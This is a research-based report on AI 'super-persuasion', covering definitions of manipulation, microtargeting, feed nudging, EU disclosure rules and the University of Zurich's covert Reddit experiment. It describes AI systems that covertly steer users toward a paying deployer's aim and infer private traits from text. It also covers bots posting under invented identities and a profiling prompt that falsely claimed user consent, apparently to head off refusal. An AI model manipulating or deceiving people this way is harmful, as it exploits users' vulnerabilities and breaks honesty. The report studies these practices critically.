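# Super-persuasion by AI systems: how to define it and what disclosure rules could require

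## What super-persuasion means

Super-persuasion is the ability of AI systems to influence people's beliefs or actions more precisely or more strongly than earlier methods could. Some writers on AI use the term for persuasion that an AI system tailors to one person's psychology, and others use it for persuasion more effective than that of the best human persuaders. Regulators are interested in both because they already have some rules for advertising and social media and need to know whether persuasive chatbots are a new kind of influence or a stronger version of an existing one.

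### One request and three systems

Suppose someone searches on their phone for what to have for dinner. The search engine shows an advert for a burger restaurant, because the restaurant has paid to reach people nearby who often order food late. The restaurant made the advert weeks ago, and thousands of other people see the same one. This is an example of microtargeting, which means choosing which ready-made message to show a small group or individual.

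Feed-based nudging influences people by ranking and selecting what they see. For example, a video app's ranking system predicts that a viewer will keep watching clips of burgers, so it places them above clips of home cooking. The viewer now sees burgers first, although nobody has made an argument to them in words.

A chatbot can go further by drawing on months of earlier conversations, from which it has inferred that this person dreads cooking alone and feels guilty about spending money. It recommends the burger restaurant as a reward for a hard week, and when the person objects to the price, it mentions a discount instead. The restaurant pays the company that runs the chatbot. Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagined a similar exchange in *Artificial Influence*, in which a user asks a virtual romantic partner what to get for dinner and it names a restaurant that pays for the mention.

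The chatbot's inferences form a psychological profile, which is a record or inference of a person's traits, values, fears, moods or vulnerabilities. Tailoring means changing a message to fit its recipient. Changing course after the complaint about price is an example of live adaptation. The deployer is the company that runs the chatbot and sets its aim. Profile-tuned persuasion is persuasion in which an AI system chooses its arguments, framing or tone based on what it knows or infers about one person's psychology. Chat histories are a rich source of this information. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal more.

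The boundaries are less clear in practice. For instance, psychographic advertisers tailor their message without a conversation by writing different versions of one advert for different personality types.

### Two senses of the term

The phrase "superhuman persuasion" reached a wide audience on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, posted on X that he expected AI to outdo humans at persuasion long before it outdid them in general intelligence. He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces the post in full. Altman did not define the phrase, but because he was comparing AI with human ability, it most naturally refers to the strength of the persuasion. He did not mention profiles.

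Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, keeps to the sense of strength and uses "superpersuasion" for AI systems that beat expert humans. Other later writers have stretched the term. Shapira, in *Using AI?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, applies "superhuman persuasion" to something closer to tailoring. Shapira imagines an interpreter that translates one speech into each listener's moral frame and checks which framing makes the heart beat faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that events had proved Altman right, but most of its cases concern people who became attached to companion chatbots or whose delusions a chatbot encouraged. Those harms are serious, but they don't show that a chatbot persuades better than a skilled human would.

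An AI system can be superhuman at persuasion without a profile of the person it is persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. The AI won, and the researchers traced the advantage to the volume of information the AI systems could deliver, which doesn't require knowing anyone's fears or values. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

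Conversely, a chatbot that rewrites a loan offer for an anxious reader is profile-tuned even if a competent salesperson would have done better. Researchers who test tailoring often compare a tailored AI message with a generic AI message, which doesn't test how either would fare against a human. The advantage of tailored messages over generic ones is also disputed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which tailored messages were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that found only small effects. Jake Teeny, a marketing researcher whose work Kellogg Insight describes, thinks AI is currently more useful for targeting adverts than for personalizing them.

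A regulator therefore has to specify which sense of super-persuasion a rule covers. A ban on using psychological data would not cover Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-heavy AI systems, and a rule that applied only above some level of persuasive skill would miss a less skilled chatbot that used an intimate profile of the user.

### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, leaving out the usual requirement of intent. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA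 was sentient, although Google had not intended this.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use "persuasion" more narrowly, for offering people reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercion, in their account, constrains a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Both are done openly, and a person who faces a threat usually knows it.

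Nudging changes the setting of a choice to influence its outcome. The idea comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommended measures such as defaults that encourage people to save for retirement. Susser and colleagues do not regard a nudge such as a nutrition label as manipulative, because it helps people reflect. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias, although the benefit may justify it.

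Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. A working definition is influence that relies on being hidden, deceiving people, or exploiting a weakness, and that gives them no reasons they can inspect. The main accounts disagree about which of these features is essential.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "hidden influence," in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by finding and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. Influence is hidden when the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A manipulator can do this by lying, for example by inventing a visit from a partner's mother to get the partner to clean the house. A manipulator can also exploit desires or mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to do what everyone else is doing, without creating false beliefs. Digital profiles matter to this account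 because they reveal the vulnerabilities of particular people, and websites and apps can adapt to exploit them.

Whether influence counts as manipulation can depend on what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see. In the dinner example, the hidden element would be the restaurant's payment, regardless of what the user knew about the profile. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that the most influential view in the field defines manipulation as hidden influence, but treats covertness only as a good proxy that can mislead in some cases.

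*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into four features. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people without any designer wanting them to, which makes it hard to apply the idea of a human schemer.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. The researchers look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's behaviour or state of mind. An incentive alone proves little, because a system may never learn to act on it.
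- **Intent.** A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a pattern from an accident, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Few people know how a feed-ranking system works, so the definition has to specify which kind of ignorance counts.
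- **Harm.** One test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. For a feed, that requires a decision about what "without" means: a random feed, one in order of time, a competitor's, or none.

Altman has since described a case that might not meet the second mark. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he worried that a model talking with the whole world might subtly convince people of something with no intention behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are hard to persuade. If Altman's scenario occurred, a definition that required a person to plan the persuasion would not cover it. Carroll and colleagues' definition might, but only if the model's behaviour looked like planning.

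El-Sayed and colleagues give less weight to a system's aims and more to its output. They divide persuasion into two kinds, rational and manipulative. Rationally persuasive output is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Susser co-wrote the paper, which quotes his earlier definition, but its own definition of manipulative output does not require covertness.

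### A case on which the accounts disagree

El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who presents good evidence for exercise but also shames clients about their bodies. If a chatbot did the same and the shaming was open, El-Sayed and colleagues would class the shaming as a manipulative technique mixed with rational persuasion. Susser and colleagues would not call it successful manipulation, because a user who recognises the pressure can take it into account. They suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation.

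Carroll and colleagues count influence that people are aware of as persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if they do not. Persuasion would therefore include harsh coaching that a user signed up for. Coercion is a strange label for the influence of an app the user can close, and it fits badly with the definition given elsewhere in the paper, which involves reducing someone's acceptable choices to one.

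If the chatbot instead shames this user because its profile of them indicates that shame works, and the user doesn't know about the profile, Susser and colleagues' test points to manipulation. If the deployer then explains the profile clearly, the test points away from manipulation again. On El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the explanation may change very little, since a person can know about a weakness and still give way to it. How much a disclosure rule could achieve depends a good deal on which view is right.

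### Rosenberg's feedback loop

All of these definitions can apply to a poster or a letter. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, tried to identify what conversation adds. He described a sequence of four steps:

1. The system exerts some targeted influence on the user.
2. It senses the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics to increase the effect.
4. It repeats the cycle, gradually maximizing its influence.

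Rosenberg borrowed the model from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system toward a goal. He compares it to a thermostat.

| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Persuading a diner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The chosen temperature | The deployer's aim, here the sale of a burger |
| Thing under control | The house | The user |
| Sensor | A thermometer | The user's replies, and possibly voice and face |
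| Controller | The thermostat | The AI system |

Rosenberg likened influence campaigns on social media to buckshot and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". He also expected platforms to store which approaches worked on each user, so that a system would learn over time whether facts, emotional appeals or insecurities moved that person most. A system that adapts during a conversation can therefore start without a psychological profile of the user and build one.

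An obvious objection is that salespeople have always done this. Rosenberg answered that AI systems would read people better, by detecting slight changes in expression, complexion or pupil size. He did not test this forecast. The AI systems that beat the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study used only text and could not see faces, and the evidence there suggests that their advantage came from the volume of information they provided.

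Rosenberg proposed that regulators consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, for example by tracking emotion through voice or face. The limit to persuasive purposes matters because tutors and doctors also watch for a reaction and adjust, and a chatbot that could not respond to what people told it would be of little use.

### How studies measure a change of mind

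In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, are randomly assigned to a persuader or a comparison group, and then rate the statement again. If the persuader group finishes at 62 on average and the comparison group at 54, the effect is 8 percentage points. This is an average shift along the scale and does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

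The size of the measured effect depends on what the comparison group did. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI system about a neutral topic, so they measured the effect of persuasion compared with almost no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, gave their comparison group cards with arguments slanted toward one side, so they measured what an AI conversation adds to reading slanted arguments. They also counted "flips", in which a person crosses the midpoint of 50 toward the persuader's goal (from 48 to 52, for example), separately from cases in which an existing view grew stronger (from 60 to 90, for example).

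Persuasion can change behaviour as well as attitudes, so both teams measured both. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Akbulut and colleagues offered petitions, appointments with advisers and ways to spend a bonus. In their health trial, conversations with the AI system changed which food supplement people preferred but made no significant difference to whether they would pay for it or consult an adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the change in attitudes lasted. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

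None of these measures can separate manipulation from good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore had a second AI system search the conversations on public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy.

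## Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's feed experiments

Companies used personal data for microtargeting and feed-based nudging long before they had chatbots that could hold a persuasive conversation. Researchers have tested both methods in large field experiments, which give some idea of how much influence a company can gain from personal data without a system that can argue with people.

### Predicting personality from likes

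Facebook users can "like" pages about bands, films, brands and almost anything else. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, showed that these likes could predict a person's personality. Their data came from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used a Facebook app, myPersonality, that offered psychological tests. The method had three steps:

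1. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes. They entered 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 otherwise.
2. They compressed the table to 100 columns with singular-value decomposition, a mathematical technique that finds likes that tend to occur together.
3. They fitted a model that predicted each test score from those 100 columns, and checked it on people whose data they had held back.

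The predictions correlated with people's questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness (a taste for novelty), 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or below for the other three main personality traits. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Likes explained only about 18% of the variation in openness scores, but the questionnaire is itself imprecise. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50.

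People often can't guess what a like reveals. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group. People therefore can't protect a private trait just by avoiding pages that mention it.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared a similar model with people's Facebook friends. Across 86,220 volunteers, the computer's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the computer needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The task was narrow, since the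 judges only had to match the volunteers' answers, and the humans did so by filling in a ten-item questionnaire. A spouse may know a great deal about how to persuade someone that a personality questionnaire wouldn't record.

### What Cambridge Analytica claimed and did

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy in the British SCL group. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that in 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting the firm's success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. SCL claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans" in its marketing material.

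Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. The FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, describes the scheme in its complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Kogan's app paid people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their Facebook profiles. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans did so, and Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained a model on the app users' survey answers and likes, used it to score the personalities of their friends, who had answered no questions, and matched the scores to voter records.

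Half of the survey participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then assured people that it would not download their names or any other identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead to their profiles. Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case* reports that in December 2019 the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had broken the law against deceptive practices. The refusals matter for disclosure because they suggest that many people will protect their data if asked plainly, a choice that the false assurance would have undermined.

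Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, went through 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) gave a much less impressive picture of the company than Nix had:

- **Data.** The claim about 5,000 data points may have been an exaggeration. The company held thousands of data points on some people, mostly from commercial data sellers, but its list of datasets included just ten psychological data points each for 30 million people.
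- **Methods.** Most of the analysis used free, widely available software. The ICO found no sign of proprietary technology.
- **Accuracy.** The models had some success with the people on whom the company had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's own staff doubted its public claims.
- **Use.** The company used its scores to find clusters of similar voters whom campaigns could target with adverts. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data.

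*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also states that the company was involved in Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The ICO, however, found no involvement in the referendum beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that supported leaving. The company could not have used Kogan's data in the referendum because the data he gave it covered American voters.

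The ICO investigated how the company handled data and did not measure whether the adverts changed anyone's vote. Its evidence fits microtargeting better than profile-tuned persuasion, because the scores helped to choose which groups received the adverts. There is no sign that an AI system composed arguments for each voter.

### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provided better evidence on whether this kind of targeting works. It reported on three real Facebook advertising campaigns, run by the researchers, that together reached more than 3.7 million people.

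Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used likes as a substitute. They looked up which likes were most common among introverts and extraverts in the myPersonality data, and asked Facebook to show the adverts to people with those interests. "Stargate" and "Computers" were used as signs of introversion, and "Making People Laugh" as a sign of extraversion. The researchers never saw anyone's profile and relied on a single like per person.

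For a British beauty retailer, designers made five adverts for introverts and five for extraverts. The researchers showed both sets to introverted and extraverted women aged 18 to 40, so two groups saw adverts that matched their personality and two saw mismatched ones. They did the same for a crossword app, with adverts for people high or low in openness. For a puzzle game, whose existing audience was fairly introverted, they only compared the company's usual text, which promised "intense action", with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day.

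The following rates come from dividing the purchases or installs in each group by the number of people whom the adverts reached.

| Campaign | Matched or tailored advert, per 1,000 people | Comparison advert, per 1,000 people | Difference, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Crossword app (installs) | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Puzzle game (installs) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

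For the beauty retailer, matching raised purchases by 54%. Hardly anyone bought anything, so this amounted to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women reached. The advertiser would still care, because the cost of each purchase fell from about £13 to about £8. But the result is no evidence that a matched advert can overpower the typical person who sees it.

The detailed results are also less consistent than the overall figures. Matching affected how many women bought something from the beauty adverts, but not how many clicked on them. In the crossword campaign, nearly all of the benefit came from people low in openness, who installed the app 9.6 times per 1,000 with the matched advert and 4.1 times per 1,000 with the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly less often with the matched advert, but the difference was not statistically significant.

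Two of the campaigns compared a matched advert with a mismatched one, so some of the difference could have come from the mismatched advert putting people off. Only the puzzle game campaign compared its matched advert with an ordinary one, and its relative gain was the smallest, at about 15%. But Matz and colleagues regard their results as a conservative estimate, because a full profile should predict personality better than a single Facebook like. Language models can now write a separate version for each person, and later trials have tested this approach.

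### Who actually saw the adverts

Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software could have distorted the comparison. An advertiser can rarely afford to reach everyone in its chosen audience. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that Facebook therefore selects which members see the advert, partly by predicting who will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy.

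Suppose a researcher aims a quiet advert and a loud one at the same group of introverts. Facebook's software adjusts who sees each advert based on who responds, so the quiet one goes mainly to women who often shop online and the loud one to students. The quiet advert sells more, partly because it reached people with more money to spend. The researcher would wrongly credit the whole difference to the match between the advert and the audience's personality.

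In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their own results. Some of the evidence supports them. Each beauty advert sold better to the audience it was designed for, so the pattern can't be due to one set of adverts simply being better. The results also held after the researchers controlled for age. But Facebook's software could have found promising buyers separately for each combination of advert and audience. Facebook also supplied only group totals, which made it hard to check whether the groups differed in other ways.

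Later research on Meta, Facebook's parent company, has made the objection more credible. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) found substantial differences between the audiences that saw competing adverts in Meta's tests, and showed that advertisers can reduce these differences by setting up their campaigns carefully. Researchers are still uncertain how much of the effect in 2017 came from delivery.

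An advertiser may not care which explanation is right, because the purchases are real either way, but a regulator should. If most of the gain came from delivery, a ban on writing adverts for particular personality types would leave most of it in place.

### Influence by ranking

A social media feed has many more posts available than anyone will read. A typical ranking system estimates how likely a user is to click on, share or reply to each post, combines these estimates into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In *Social media dependency with the precision of an algorithm*, Maurin Hakala adds that the system refines its choices as users respond, and argues that this can encourage dependence on the platform.

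In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on whether emotions spread through the feed. It covered 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The reverse happened among users who saw fewer negative posts.

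The effect was tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure how people feel. The experiment became notorious mainly because Facebook had not told the participants about it. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as consent. A company can change what hundreds of thousands of people see in this way, and they have no practical way to notice.

Meta and outside academics tested larger changes around the 2020 US election, this time on users who had agreed to take part. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and another removed reshared posts. A third experiment reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about one-third for 23,377 Facebook users, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Munger's *Do Echo Chambers Cause Echo Chambers?*

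Cunningham (2023) estimates that these changes shifted affective polarization (hostility toward supporters of the other party) by less than 0.03 standard deviations. That would be less than one point on a 0–100 scale if answers had a standard deviation of 25. For comparison, Cunningham estimates that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* notes that removing reshared posts did substantially reduce both the political content people saw from untrustworthy sources and their clicks on partisan news. It recommends that future surveys ask about the specific content people saw as well as their stable political attitudes, which may be slow to change.

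These experiments don't show that feeds are harmless. Cunningham argues that their small effects are compatible with large effects across society. If a feed changes what politicians and publishers choose to post, for example, it affects everyone, including people in the comparison group. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) acknowledges that experiments that alter individual people's feeds can't measure such effects. An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital platforms has often neglected differences between the groups that campaigns target.

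A later experiment on X altered the feed more selectively and found a clearer change in attitudes. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* describes how researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants without the company's help. During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts up or down if they expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After about ten days, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt roughly 2 percentage points warmer toward the other party than the comparison group, and people who had seen more felt about 2 points colder.

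The X experiment's result is not directly comparable to the 12.9 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems achieved in conversation. Feelings about a rival party are probably harder to shift than views on an unfamiliar policy, and the X experiment was not designed to argue for anything. But it shows that ranking alone can change attitudes, at least briefly, when the system selects posts by what they express.

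### Yeung's "hypernudge"

In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung named this kind of influence "hypernudge." Software keeps adjusting a hypernudge with data, whereas an ordinary nudge is the same for everyone who encounters it. The software can change a person's options in response to what that person does, send the data back to the company for other uses, and draw on trends across the population.

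Ranked feeds also adapt to their users. If someone lingers over videos about debt, the next batch may contain more of them, and the company can use what it has learned to rank videos for similar people. This feedback loop is much like the one Rosenberg described for conversational AI, so adaptation alone can't distinguish chatbots from older systems.

The feedback loops of feeds and chatbots differ in what information the system gets and what it can change. A feed records that a person stopped at a video but has to infer why, and it can respond only by selecting from existing posts. A person may tell a chatbot that they are afraid of losing their home, and the chatbot can write its next sentence about that fear.

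### What Europeans can already find out

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to disclose information about both adverts and feeds. Platforms must label each advert as an advert and name the person or company behind it, as well as whoever paid for it if that was someone else. They must also disclose targeting by giving users meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see the advert and, where possible, how to change them. Separate EU rules add duties for political adverts.

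The Act also bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and from using profiling to target adverts at users they know to be children. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024) discusses both bans as limits on the manipulation of consumers.

For feeds, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, which select and rank content. They must say which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options for changing them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. This resembles the time-ordered feed in the 2020 experiments, which changed what people saw without measurably changing their political attitudes.

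These very large services must also keep a public archive of the adverts they show, including the content, the advertiser, the main targeting parameters and the number of people reached. Journalists can use it to look up adverts that were not targeted at them. Adverts stay in the archive for a year after they last appear.

Matz and colleagues' method reveals a gap in these duties. If they ran the beauty campaign in the EU today, Facebook could accurately tell a woman that she saw an advert because of her age, her sex and her interest in "Stargate". She would not learn that the advertiser had used "Stargate" as a sign of introversion and designed the advert to suit introverts. Facebook might not know this either. To close the gap, a rule would have to require the advertiser to disclose the inference as well as the data behind it.

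Maurin Hakala draws a related distinction between transparency, which lets people examine how a system works, and explainability, which lets a person understand a particular outcome that affects them. A list of ranking criteria in the terms and conditions provides some transparency, but users can't learn from it why they were shown a particular video.

The Act's rules on adverts and feeds don't fit private chatbot conversations well, because they are designed for content that exists before the user arrives and can therefore be stored in an archive. The table compares typical cases, but one company can combine adverts, feeds and chatbots, for example when an advert in a feed opens a chat with an AI salesperson.

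| | Targeted advert | Ranked feed | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the system personalize?** | Who sees a ready-made message, and sometimes which version | Which posts appear, and in what order | The arguments, framing and tone |
| **Who writes the message?** | The advertiser, sometimes with AI tools | Other users, publishers and advertisers | The AI system, in pursuit of the deployer's aim |
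| **Does it answer back?** | No | No, but it reorders later posts in response to behaviour | Yes, within the conversation |
| **What data does it gather?** | Views, clicks and purchases | Clicks, shares, replies and viewing time | What people write, including their objections, worries and reasons |
| **Can an outsider inspect a copy?** | Yes, on very large platforms in the EU, through the public archive | Often the individual posts, but rarely one person's whole feed | Usually only if the user or the company shares the conversation |

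## The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a debating forum on Reddit to test whether the accounts' replies could change people's minds. For some replies, an AI system first analysed the recipient's earlier posts. Matz and colleagues had matched ready-made adverts to groups of Facebook users, but in the Zurich experiment an AI system wrote a new message for each person.

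### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/changemyview, has nearly four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and every direct reply has to challenge some part of that opinion. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers used deltas as their measure of success. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the procedure:

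1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions: generic, personalized or "community aligned".
3. In the personalized condition only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models drafted 16 replies. In the generic condition they saw only the post, and in the personalized condition they also saw the inferred attributes. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a model they had trained further on replies that had won deltas in the past.
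5. Another model chose the best draft through a knockout tournament.
6. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, centred on about 15 minutes.

The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, but Reddit soon hid the comments of 21 of them from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The remaining 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments over about four months.

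A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before it was posted, but the accounts still used invented identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments from the experiment and found first-person identity claims in 42.9% of them.

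### How a language model infers traits from text

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people's test results before they could predict anything from Facebook likes. A language model can often skip that step, because it has already learned from its training text which phrases go with which places, jobs and stages of life. For example, someone who complains about council tax and mentions sitting A-levels in the year of the London Olympics is probably British and born around 1994.

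404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions that the Zurich researchers gave their profiling model. The model was to judge age from mentions of college, first jobs, parenting or retirement, and location from regional slang and local sports teams, though it could answer "unknown". The researchers also told the model that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it need not worry about privacy. The users had not consented, and the researchers may have included the claim to keep the model from refusing.

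*Beyond Memorization* (2023), a separate study, tested how well nine language models could make this kind of inference from Reddit comments. The models guessed eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with a first guess that was right 85.5% of the time overall and 86% of the time for location. The study used human readers' judgments as the correct answers, and those readers could also see which forums the comments came from. The results therefore apply to people who had left enough clues for a human to find, and accuracy fell as the clues became harder. In another test, a language model tried to draw the information out of simulated users in conversation and guessed correctly on its first try 59.2% of the time.

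Personality seems harder to infer. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook status updates. The models' estimates correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at an average of 0.29. Kosinski and colleagues did better for openness and extraversion, but Peters and Matz had not trained the models for the task.

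Those models are now several generations old. The more recent *GraphProfiler* (2026) links inferences to the texts they came from. One of its prompts includes an instruction not to guess from stereotypes and requires a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a short reason that cites the clues. A deployer could in principle show this reason to the person concerned, although a model's stated reason is not always the true basis of its answer.

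People can't do much to protect themselves. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that some users remove sensitive details by hand before they write to a chatbot, but that this is tedious and they often fail to remove everything. Browser extensions can highlight personal information, but users would also have to notice less obvious clues, such as slang, a sports team or a school year.

### What the draft reported

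The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They dropped those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The table shows how often each kind of reply earned a delta.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

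Personalized replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, a difference well within the range of chance. If the three AI groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 7 points in favour of generic replies to nearly 10 points in favour of personalized ones. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain from personalization, and controlled trials have since provided better evidence.

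A gain from personalization might have been hard to find here, partly because people posting on r/changemyview already explain what they believe and why, so even the generic replies responded to an individual's reasoning. The researchers also reported no check on whether the inferred attributes were correct. Four of the five attributes were demographic, and only political orientation indicates much about a person's values, so this was at most a weak test of profile-tuned persuasion.

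### Why the comparison with humans is weak

The draft's most striking claim was that AI replies succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a University of Melbourne commentary, calls the study methodologically weak because it lacked control measures. That criticism is fair for the comparison with humans, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human persuaders, but a little harsh for the comparison between personalized and generic replies, which was randomized.

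The average human comment on the forum is a poor guide to what a person could achieve by trying. Some members write a careful case and others write a single sentence. Many may answer the same post, although the poster might reward only one of them. The AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts every time, and the median comment in Jaidka and Ahmed's archive was 226 words long.

The researchers partly addressed this by looking separately at "experts", members who had already won at least 30 deltas and had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Personalized replies had a higher success rate than 98% of these experts, and generic replies had a higher rate than 96%. But the experts' rates came from that earlier year, when they answered different posts and chose which ones to answer.

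Votes could also have affected the results. *I understand your perspective* (2026) explains that any Reddit user can vote or comment on a post in the forum. A poster may take a reply more seriously if other readers have visibly approved of it, and early replies have longer to collect votes. The researchers found that their results held when they controlled for how quickly a reply appeared, but they reported no similar adjustment for votes.

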